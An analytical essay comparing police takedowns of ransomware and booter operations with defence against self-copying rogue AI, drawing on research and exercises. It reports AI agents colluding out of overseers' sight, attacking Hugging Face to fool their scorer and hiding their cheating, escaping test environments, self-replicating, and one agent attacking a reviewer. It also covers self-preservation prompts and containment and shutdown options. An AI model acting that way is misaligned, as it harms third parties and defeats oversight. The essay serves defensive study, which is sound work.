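The operation against LockBit tried to destroy the gang's reputation as well as its servers. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), the FBI and police from several other countries seized 34 servers, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine. They also took over LockBit's leak site and used it, with its countdown clocks, to publish information about the gang. Affiliates who logged in found a message that the police had their details. The NCA also announced that LockBit had kept data belonging to victims who had paid to have it deleted.

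LockBit had a new site within five days. In May the police named its leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and Britain, the United States and Australia imposed sanctions on him. The NCA said active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and average monthly LockBit attacks in Britain had dropped by 73 per cent.

LockBit stayed weak for much longer than Emotet had. Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025* ranked it first among ransomware groups in 2024 and 35th in 2025, but Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* ranked it fourth, with 163 victims in three months. So the damage to LockBit lasted about two years. That estimate is uncertain because both rankings depend on victims that gangs choose to list, and LockBit padded its list with old and invented victims after the takedown.

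Affiliates who left LockBit didn't necessarily give up ransomware. Google Cloud reports that police operations and internal quarrels had crippled several leading groups, but that Qilin and another established group, Akira, took their place. New groups can also grow quickly. The Gentlemen, for example, went from 40 listed victims in the last quarter of 2025 to 166 in the first quarter of 2026.

### Operation Endgame

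Europol, the European Union's police agency, began coordinating Operation Endgame in May 2024. The operation attacks the botnets and password-stealing programs that many gangs use to get into victims' systems, instead of pursuing one ransomware brand at a time. These are its main rounds of seizures.

| Date | Main targets | Servers | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SmokeLoader, Bumblebee and others | Over 100 | Over 2,000 |
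| May 2025 | DanaBot, Qakbot, Bumblebee and others | About 300 | 650 |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 20 |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 | 218 |

The June 2026 figures come from *Global Cyber Strike Disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC Malware Networks* (Albanian Daily News, 2026), which also reports that the authorities restricted the use of cryptocurrency worth more than €41 million. The November 2026 server count comes from *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (Zorz, 2026). The domain count for that month comes from the Dutch police, who add that the partners cleaned 681 infected websites.

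Server counts, like arrest counts, measure what the police did. How often the same malware reappears is more informative. Police hit Bumblebee in 2024 and had to hit it again a year later. StealC needed a second operation after five months, and DanaBot was back in about six. Endgame's organisers seem to expect this, since they treat the operation as a continuing campaign. Repeated seizures may still wear a group down, but nobody has yet published a good estimate of how many ransomware attacks Endgame has prevented.

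### Attack-for-hire websites

The best measurements of what takedowns achieve come from studying *booters*, websites that let customers pay $10 or $20 a month to knock someone else's internet connection or website offline by flooding it with traffic. Many customers are teenagers attacking rivals in online games. Researchers run decoy machines that booters try to use in their attacks, so they can count attacks every week, which nobody can do for ransomware.

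In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues compared the number of attacks each week with the number expected from the trend and the time of year. They found five significant falls that coincided with action against booters or hackers.

| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
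| Court sentences a man over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police close Webstresser, a large booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing and other actions over the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Some of the matches behind these estimates could be luck, because the researchers looked for periods when attacks had dropped and then matched them to events, with more than a dozen to choose from. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, studied the December 2018 seizures separately using data from internet companies and also found a temporary fall, though a smaller one.

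After the Webstresser closure, attacks fell on targets in the United States and several European countries, but did not fall by a statistically significant amount in Russia. Collier and colleagues link this to Russia's approach to extradition. However, attacks on Russian targets fell by 33 per cent after the FBI's action that December, so Russia's approach to extradition can't be the whole explanation.

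A British advertising campaign came closer to a controlled test. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA paid for Google adverts that warned people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. During the campaign, attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Attacks on British targets began rising again soon after the adverts ended. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds.

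Police then launched a much larger operation. On 14 December 2022 they seized the domains of the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating, and in May 2023 they targeted 11, nine of them for a second time. The NCA also ran fake booters to collect customers' details, then warned those customers. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, tracked what happened to both groups.

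| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that came back | 25 | 11 |
| Median time until they returned | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks | Fell by 20–40% for about six weeks | No clear effect |

The 20 to 40 per cent figure summarises four data sources. The statistical models behind it imply a fall of 13 to 43 per cent, and even those estimates may be too high, because attacks often dip around Christmas.

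The returning sites lost 80 to 90 per cent of their visitors, yet the number of attacks recovered. Customers seem to have found other suppliers. The two biggest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both rounds of seizures, and small new ones took up much of the remaining demand. Police face the same replacement problem in the drug trade. The seizures did have other effects. Twenty-three operators did not return after December 2022, and users of one large forum became more afraid of arrest. Fear might reduce attacks in the long run, but it had not by mid-2023.

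A ransomware gang may be harder to replace than a booter, because its developers need more skill and its affiliates need to trust them with large sums. LockBit's two bad years are consistent with that. The six-week effect on booters is therefore a poor guide to what a well-planned operation against a ransomware gang would achieve, but it does justify suspicion of victory announcements.

### Payments and victims

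Chainalysis estimates ransom payments by tracing cryptocurrency. It revises the totals upwards as it identifies more of the criminals' accounts, so these figures are approximate. The shares of victims who paid are from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

| Year | Total ransom payments | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $0.6 billion | 78.9% |
| 2023 | $1.25 billion | 72.2% |
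| 2024 | $0.89 billion | 63.8% |
| 2025 | $0.82 billion | 28.8% |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026) says total ransom payments for 2025 may eventually reach $900 million or more, which would erase the decline from 2024. The number of victims rose by half in 2025, to a record. Check Point Research counted 2,416 victims on leak sites in the last quarter of 2025 and 2,122 in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 977 in the first quarter of 2024.

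Payments and victims can move in opposite directions because

total payments = victims × share who pay × average payment

In 2025 the share of victims who paid fell by more than half, which outweighed the rise in the number of victims. The median payment rose by 368 per cent to nearly $60,000.

The victim counts are also biased, because gangs mostly list victims who haven't paid. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 companies a year. If 60 per cent pay quickly, about 400 appear on leak sites. If only 30 per cent pay, about 700 appear, a rise of 75 per cent with no increase in attacks. Some of the record numbers may therefore reflect more victims refusing to pay, which hurts the gangs.

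Police can claim part of the credit for lower payments. Free decryption keys, sanctions and the discovery that LockBit kept stolen data even after victims paid all gave victims reasons not to pay. But companies also have better backups and security than they did in 2021, and the figures don't show which of these mattered most.

### Deleting malware from private computers

Seizing a botnet's servers leaves its software on the victims' machines, where it may still accept new commands. Few owners know it is there, so American law now lets the FBI delete it without asking them first.

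The FBI's main legal basis for removing malware remotely is Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. Federal judges could once authorise most searches only within their own judicial district, one of 94, so cleaning up a national botnet might have taken dozens of warrants. Since December 2016, a single judge has been able to approve remote searches of hacked computers spread over five or more districts. Prosecutors treat deleting the malware as seizing it. The FBI still needs probable cause and must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, though it can do so afterwards.

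The FBI used this power against PlugX, a program that hackers working for the Chinese government used for spying. Sekoia, a French security company, had paid $7 for control of an internet address from which many copies received commands. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which the FBI tested to make sure it did not affect anything else or collect the contents of files. Between August 2024 and January 2025, under nine warrants, the FBI used the command to remove PlugX from about 4,258 computers in the United States. It then told the owners through their internet providers.

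The warrants replace each owner's consent with a judge's permission, which is much faster to get when there are thousands of owners. But the judge hears only the government's side, and a faulty command could break a computer whose owner never agreed to the risk. The warrants also covered only American machines, so police elsewhere needed authority under their own laws.

Deleting malware doesn't stop the criminals from infecting computers again. In August 2023 the FBI took over Qakbot, a botnet of some 700,000 computers, and made the computers download an uninstaller. Qakbot's operators were sending out a new version by December.

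### Attacks with AI agents

By 2025, some criminals and government hackers were using AI agents to do much of the work of breaking in. A person sets the goal, and the software chooses the steps, runs the hacking tools and reacts to the results. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency said the agents exploited familiar weaknesses, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently. Good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The agents are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now.

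The FBI followed on 5 December with a warning about campaigns that had been running since at least October. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) notes that people still direct these attacks, and that the FBI gave no number of incidents. In one October campaign, Chinese hackers targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware in nine. In another, they sometimes gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. A takedown that takes months to prepare can't interrupt an attack that fast.

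Much of the FBI's warning concerned ARTEX, a free security-testing program that attackers adopted within weeks of its release in July. The code-sharing site GitHub removed it on 8 October after reports of abuse. By late November, a search had found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which had first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to legitimate researchers, and the number might have grown even faster if GitHub had done nothing. But removing a public copy did not stop the program from spreading, even though it relied on people to copy it. An AI that copied itself would not need people to spread it.

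Police may do better to target servers and access to AI models than the code. The NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks partly to cheap models that anyone can download and partly to people who illegally resell access to commercial ones. Police can pursue the resellers, but they can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Defenders have not been able to use AI as freely as attackers. An NCSC official made this point in September and expected attacks to grow while automated defences struggled to keep up (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The FBI now recommends containing AI attacks automatically but wants a person to approve payments (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Disconnecting a computer by mistake is usually easy to reverse, but money sent to a thief may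 never be recovered.

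## How does a self-copying AI differ from a human insurgent movement?

Unlike ARTEX, an AI capable of *self-replication* could spread without people's help. It would copy its weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves) and supporting software to other computers, where the copies would run. AI systems can now do this in tests, but there is no confirmed case of one spreading this way on its own outside tests.

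### What AI systems can do in tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on tasks that self-replication would require, such as passing a financial company's identity checks or buying computing time. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time across 11 of these tests, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The models did worst at the later stages, which were installing a copy on a new computer and keeping access to it. AISI concluded that they were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

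AISI scored these skills separately. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could complete a whole sequence of breaking into a server, installing a copy of a model there and getting it running.

| Model | Attempts | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 6 (16%) |
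| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 (33%) |

The table leaves out runs in which the model refused, which were common for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead. Only the Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves.

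In a separate experiment, the smaller Qwen model spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave one instruction at the start, and each copy passed it on to the next. But they put an easily exploited flaw in every target, left out the usual defences and told the model where to find each machine. They think the main obstacle outside an experiment would be finding vulnerable computers powerful enough to run a copy.

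A model that can copy itself may never try to. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes a study by Xudong Pan of Fudan University and colleagues, in which 11 of 32 models copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed," which supplied the motive. When AISI's results came out, the UK government said that no model in its tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

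### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents acted together against their developer's wishes, though not to copy themselves. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it had accidentally given some agents impossible tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how to fool the program scoring their tests.

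The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, and the company could remove non-public information from their account. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

Air and colleagues mention that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also escaped from a sealed test environment, though it did not copy itself. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside test environments.

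The Hugging Face attack is the closest thing so far to an insurgency by AI agents. But OpenAI had started every agent and was paying for the computers they ran on, so the attack doesn't show whether the agents could have kept running without OpenAI's support.

### Recruits and supplies

A rebel recruiter has to persuade people to risk their lives for a cause that may succeed without them, and then someone has to train them. An AI that copies itself needs only another computer, and the copy starts with all the skills of the original.

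Even so, copies may not always cooperate. When Air and colleagues told copies of the larger Qwen model to attack further targets, none of 114 refused at the second target, but 327 of 421 refused at the third. The researchers varied the wording of their instructions, which may explain much of the difference, but the results still show that identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour.

Guerrillas need food and shelter, while copies of an AI need chips, electricity and an internet connection. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two advanced chips, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. At those prices, running 10,000 copies would cost roughly $440 million to $700 million a year, more than half of what ransomware victims worldwide paid in 2025. Hijacked computers would cost the AI nothing, but the owners of such expensive machines might notice that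 someone else was using them.

Some AI agents can spread more easily. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes agents that are defined by a few text files and use a separate AI model to do their thinking. Such an agent can copy itself by copying the files, but it depends more on outside resources. If it uses a commercial model, the company that runs the model can cut it off.

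According to Air and colleagues, the rogue replication threat model that METR proposed in 2024 treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. An obvious objection is that such agents would have few resources. The largest AI companies have hundreds of thousands of chips or more, so they could run far more copies of better models. Rogue agents would struggle to compete with them for honest work, and the companies could use their own models to find and fix the flaws that the rogue agents relied on.

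The defenders' advantage in chips is a strong argument against the idea that a few thousand stolen servers could overpower everyone else. It is a weaker argument against the idea that copies could survive and do damage, because having more chips doesn't reveal which computers the copies are running on. The Taliban were much poorer than the United States and outlasted it. But the United States could leave Afghanistan, while governments and companies can't leave the internet, so a rogue AI couldn't win just by waiting for its opponents to lose interest.

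### How fast could copies spread?

Each successful replication in the tests took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy made another each hour and nobody removed any, one copy would become about a thousand in ten hours and a million in twenty. The Taliban, by contrast, needed about five years to recover after 2001. Companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 figure that Air and colleagues cite.

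The calculation mostly shows that copying would not be the bottleneck. The copies would run short of suitable computers long before they numbered a million. Many attempts would also fail. The larger Qwen model succeeded in only 6 per cent of its attacks on the third target, excluding refusals. At that rate, a copy would have to make about 17 attempts, on average, to produce one replacement before someone shut it down.

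Copying itself quickly also makes the AI easier to notice than a guerrilla movement that grows slowly, which may escape attention for years. The sudden rise in file transfers and chip use still might not look suspicious, since legitimate AI companies also move large models between servers.

### A threshold for growth

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, argue that the number of agents could decide whether they die out or multiply. In their model, *N* agents cooperate in trying to gain the computers or accounts they need to run more agents. They succeed in a given period with probability *p*(*N*). If they succeed, they add an average of *κ* new agents for each existing one. Whether or not they succeed, they lose a fraction *μ* of their number as defenders shut agents down or budgets run out. The expected change over one period is

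*N* × (*κ* × *p*(*N*) − *μ*)

The population therefore grows only if *p*(*N*) is greater than *μ*/*κ*. When agents work separately, each one's chance of success is the same however many there are, so no population threshold exists. When they cooperate, a larger group may succeed more often. Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through many possible steps, in which each further step multiplies the number of paths to explore. They also assume that the useful work agents do rises in proportion to their number. Under these assumptions, every doubling of the group cuts its chance of failure by the same proportion:

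1 − *p*(*N*) = (1 − *p*₀) × (*N*/*N*₀)^(−*β*)

Here *p*₀ is the success rate of a group of size *N*₀ that someone has already tested, and *β* measures how much cooperation helps. Setting *p*(*N*) equal to *μ*/*κ* gives the threshold:

*N*\* = *N*₀ × [(1 − *p*₀) / (1 − *μ*/*κ*)]^(1/*β*)

In the example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10 per cent of the time, growth requires a 20 per cent success rate, and *β* is 0.035, so the threshold is about 463 agents. A company that tested 16 agents would expect their numbers to fall and might think the model safe, but 500 of the same agents would multiply. The other rows in this table apply the formula to different assumptions.

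| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Original example | 463 |
| Cooperation helps twice as much (*β* = 0.07) | 86 |
| Cooperation helps half as much (*β* = 0.0175) | About 13,400 |
| Agents disappear 50% faster, so growth requires 30% | About 21,000 |

The threshold is so sensitive to *β* that nobody could predict it without good measurements. Crawley and Tanaka say that OpenAI's published data on cooperation in cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, although OpenAI has run about 10,000 together on a mathematics problem. They don't claim that any existing group is near a threshold. The last row suggests that defenders could gain a lot by removing agents somewhat faster.

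The most doubtful assumption is that each success adds agents in proportion to the number already running, so that one break-in gives 1,000 agents ten times as many new computers as it would give 100 agents. That might be true if the agents found a flaw in very common software. If each success added only a fixed number of machines, growth would eventually stop. With 100 new agents per success and losses of 10 per cent per period, for example, the population could never stay above 1,000. Two other assumptions are that suitable computers don't run out and that large groups are no easier to detect than small ones.

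### Fear, leaders and defectors

The risk of death or prison keeps many people out of gangs and insurgencies. Deterrence requires an opponent that notices a threat, weighs the consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubt that threats would restrain a powerful rogue AI, because it is unlikely to share a human adversary's incentives. If it could also copy itself and secure its own computers or energy, then economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force might lose their effect.

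Copying strengthens this argument, because losing one copy may matter little if others keep pursuing the same goal. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tests but would give the others useful information. Long-running agents looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

However, the agents did react to the prospect of a penalty. They expected the scoring program to disqualify cheaters, so they worked hard to disguise their cheating. Threats may therefore influence an AI without making it behave better. The agents risked only a failed test, so their behavior is weak evidence of how an AI would respond to a threat to shut down every copy.

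Copies might be able to replace a leader more easily than people can, since each has the same abilities and could take over the leader's notes. Still, leaders seem to have mattered in the Hugging Face incident. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. By the morning of 12 July the runs of all the main coordinators had ended, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. But the runs of many ordinary agents had ended too, and the attack was not producing the information the agents were looking for, so it is hard to tell how much the loss of the coordinators contributed. Researchers who study the killing of terrorist leaders face the same problem.

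Few agents defected. During the main part of the attack, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board soon joined in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* describes one case in which an agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Such a refusal helps defenders only if they hear about it, and most of the usual ways to encourage informers, such as protecting their families, would not work on an AI.

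But defenders might not need a defector if they captured a copy. An interrogator can question a prisoner only a limited number of times, and the prisoner remembers earlier questions. Researchers can restart a captured AI from the same point thousands of times, try different inputs and see which ones make it reveal its plans or stop working. What they learn may apply to every other copy. Copies of ordinary malware can be similarly alike, which let the FBI delete PlugX from thousands of computers with one command built into the malware.

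This advantage would shrink if the copies changed. In the tests, copies with the same weights used different software settings and methods of transferring files. Air and colleagues suggest that a capable AI might also switch to another model. Defenders also couldn't treat the weights as proof of guilt, since many people lawfully run the same downloadable models.

### Goals and grievances

A government can sometimes weaken an insurgency by addressing the reasons people joined it, as Britain did when it offered citizenship to many Chinese people in Malaya. The nearest equivalent for AI may be correcting the instructions or training that produced the behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had often started with impossible tasks, so OpenAI could have removed one cause of the attack by giving them tasks they could complete. Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, gives a broader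 reason why an agent might start unauthorised copies inside an AI company. Developers train models to pursue solutions very aggressively, which also encourages them to cheat when a task is too hard.

Changing how a company trains its next model would not change copies that had already escaped. Negotiating with them would also be difficult, even if their goals left room for a bargain. When the PKK said it was leaving Turkey, nobody had independently verified how many fighters it had. Nobody could be sure they had counted every copy of an AI either, and a single hidden copy could start spreading again.

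Defenders may not know what a self-copying AI is trying to achieve. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and the investigation of public data. The most consistent finding was that interviewees were sceptical about applying frameworks for human threats directly to AI. One investigator called the comparison "more restrictive than helpful". A new hacking group has a budget, a legal position and usually a known political background, which help analysts predict what it will do, but an escaped AI might have none of these. In a case that several interviewees discussed, an AI agent instructed to get its code accepted responded to a rejection by trying to damage the reviewer's reputation.

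Another interviewee thought the existing methods would still be useful if analysts stated which human assumptions they were making. Bollinger and colleagues also point out that analysts would have plenty of context about an AI that goes wrong inside a bank or ministry, including its official task and the systems it can reach. These interviews show what experienced people expect, but when the researchers published in June 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face attack, nobody had been able to test the methods on a confirmed loss of control.

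### Hosts instead of neighbours

A government can ask a guerrilla's neighbours for information, but someone whose server is running a rogue AI may not know it is there. The AI therefore has little need to frighten its hosts into silence, win them over with services, or limit its attacks to keep their sympathy. It still has reason to avoid anything that would make them check their machines.

A self-copying AI's dependence on computers gives defenders a different source of information. Bollinger and colleagues argue that the most capable AI agents have to send each step of their reasoning through a small number of cloud companies. They consider traffic to those companies the most reliable place to look for an escaped AI. A few companies with good records could then provide some of the information that thousands of villagers provide in a counterinsurgency, at much less risk than a villager takes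 by informing on guerrillas. But much of this information is private, so outside investigators would often need legal powers or the companies' consent to see it.

The dependence on large companies may not last. In October 2026 Anthropic said its experiments suggested that small models could be months away from replicating themselves on household devices. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* gives smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes as examples. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), the company expects such an AI to be "challenging to shut down". A model small enough for an oven would be much less capable than the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but it would not need a cloud company, and few people check their household devices for intrusions.

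## Which lessons carry over to AI defenders?

Nobody has yet had to stop an AI that was spreading on its own outside a test, so plans for doing so are based on exercises and theoretical studies. These provide weaker evidence than wars or police operations, but they suggest which rules would cause trouble first.

### An exercise with a rogue AI

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. At the start of the scenario, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later, the players learn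 that the attackers were AI agents acting on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories, for unknown reasons.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. These responses conflicted, since the United States could hardly threaten China while asking for its help. Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

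The players thought the government was poor at shutting down robots, vehicles and control systems. It would need help from the companies that make, sell and run them, some foreign, and would depend on network owners for information about what the AI was doing. In two runs, players worried about how building shutdown switches into so many products would affect civil rights. Players also wanted rules of engagement for this kind of opponent before they had to face it.

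A two-hour game can't show which response would work, and the players were pessimistic partly because the AI in the scenario had already spread everywhere. But few of their difficulties came from rules on harm. They couldn't prove who had attacked, and they lacked the authority or the technical means to switch off other people's machines.

### Measures of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) looks at measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might take quickly and alone.

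Nuclear warheads exploded in space produce an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. But each blast produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 of them. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

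Shutting down the internet would cut the AI's copies off from each other. The easiest target may be the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, nine of them American. But other servers store the addresses for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean disabling more than 1,500 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Even if this worked, people would have to hunt down the surviving copies without the internet.

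Vermeer considers AI tools more promising, though speculative. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the rogue AI's computers and use up the processing power it needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. A capable rogue AI might wipe out the vermin, and people might lose control of the hunter/killer AI.

None of this shows that ordinary measures would fail. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, but thinks they would probably be better where the authorities know which machines to target.

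### Graduated responses

Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes three classes of response in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. An authority would move up a class only when the incident did roughly as much damage as the response would cause.

| | AI that resists control | Systems that get out of hand by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic off-switches, sealed environments, human checkpoints |
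| Class 1 | Cutting off networks and computing | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| Class 2 | Shutting down power and factories | Shutdowns across several countries |

Against an AI that resists, officials would approve each step and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was over. Accidents would trip circuit-breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices collapse. This requires permission for the most drastic decisions and removes the delay where a mistake is easy to reverse. But defenders may not know at first which kind of incident they are facing, and the framework doesn't include a way to find out.

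### Must a hunter be as free as its target?

Gruetzemacher also writes that a hunter/killer AI "will likely need to be as unconstrained as the rogue AI." If that is right, law-abiding defenders have a serious problem, and Byrnes's fear that people will not trust a good AI with wide powers becomes more pressing. But the paper gives no argument for the claim and cites Vermeer, who is less sure. Vermeer says a constrained hunter might be unable to compete, but that its access to whole data centres might make up for the constraints, since the rogue AI would have to scrounge for computing power.

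Calling a hunter "unconstrained" could mean several things. A hunter needs to get into other people's computers, but the law can allow that, as it did when the FBI deleted the spying program PlugX from infected computers.

A hunter also needs to act quickly. Suppose the number of copies grows by 10 per cent an hour. If a judge takes a day to approve each list of infected machines, there will be about ten times as many copies before the hunter can act on it. The judge could remove that delay by approving in advance the deletion of a particular program wherever it turned up. The hunter could still be forbidden to read files, damage the host computer or touch any other software.

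It is much less clear that a hunter needs to be free to hurt bystanders or ignore orders to stop. Being willing to crash a hospital's computers would help only if the rogue AI was hiding in them and the hunter had no gentler way to remove it. A hunter that no one can stop might also become a second rogue AI.

Gruetzemacher weakens the claim further by suggesting that hunters would be most useful after other measures had contained the rogue AI. A contained AI can't copy itself freely, so the hunter would have more time to ask permission. The claim is most plausible for an AI that keeps rewriting itself and is still spreading through countries that haven't authorised anyone to act. A hunter might then need broad freedom to improvise, which nobody knows how to grant safely.

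### Information from companies

In Iraq, people gave fewer useful tips in the week after American-led forces killed civilians. The lesson that restraint brings in information partly applies to AI defenders, but their information would come mainly from cloud, payment and network companies. Goodwill matters less than it did in Iraq, where villagers could withhold what they knew, because a court can order a company to hand over its records, at least within the defender's own country.

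Companies still have reasons to keep quiet about break-ins. Reporting one can drive away customers and invite lawsuits, and most victims of the Hive ransomware group did not tell the authorities. If a defender became known for wiping customers' machines or keeping their data, companies would have another reason not to call, especially foreign companies that the defender could not compel. This effect seems likely, but nobody has measured it the way researchers measured tips in Iraq.

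### Police methods

Jones and Libicki found that policing ended far more terrorist groups than military force did, though governments tend to use police against weaker groups. Against a rogue AI, policing would mean identifying particular machines, then using warrants to seize servers, close accounts and delete software. Military force would mean damaging anything the AI might be using, for example with a nuclear electromagnetic pulse.

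The preference for policing carries over well to small outbreaks, and might even apply to fairly large ones. Large terrorist groups can usually outgun the police, but a thousand copies of an AI on rented servers have no guns, and if the copies are identical, police may be able to delete them all in the same way. Police methods would fail against copies that controlled weapons or power stations, or that nobody could find.

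### Bargaining with an AI

More terrorist groups ended through politics than in any other way. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that people could bargain with AIs too, if AIs had some legal rights. At present, an AI whose goals differ from its owner's can expect the owner to shut it down or retrain it, so it has a reason to attack first. That gives people a reason to shut it down sooner. The article illustrates this with a game.

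| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack, and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have had under peace. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects the worst. The two sides can't simply sign a peace treaty either, because the victim of a successful attack could no longer go to court to enforce it.

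Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and bring basic lawsuits. An AI could then trade a cancer cure for computing time, and both sides would lose the benefit of future deals if they went to war. In the table, if trade adds more than 2,000 to each side's payoff from peace, neither side does better by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so each side also has to trust the other to choose peace.

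The proposal is better suited to preventing a revolt than to ending one. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy or improve themselves or to keep their activities private, so an AI spreading in secret would already have broken the terms. They also expect the incentives to work only on AIs of moderate power, which could threaten people but would risk heavy losses in a war.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein gives reasons to expect peace between humans and AIs to be harder to negotiate than peace between humans. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do, so the two sides may disagree about who would win. An AI that is rapidly becoming more powerful can't credibly promise to keep today's terms next year. AIs may also have no cities, civilians or territory, so the sides couldn't agree to spare each other's cities or stay behind a border. He suggests giving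 AIs some territory as one remedy.

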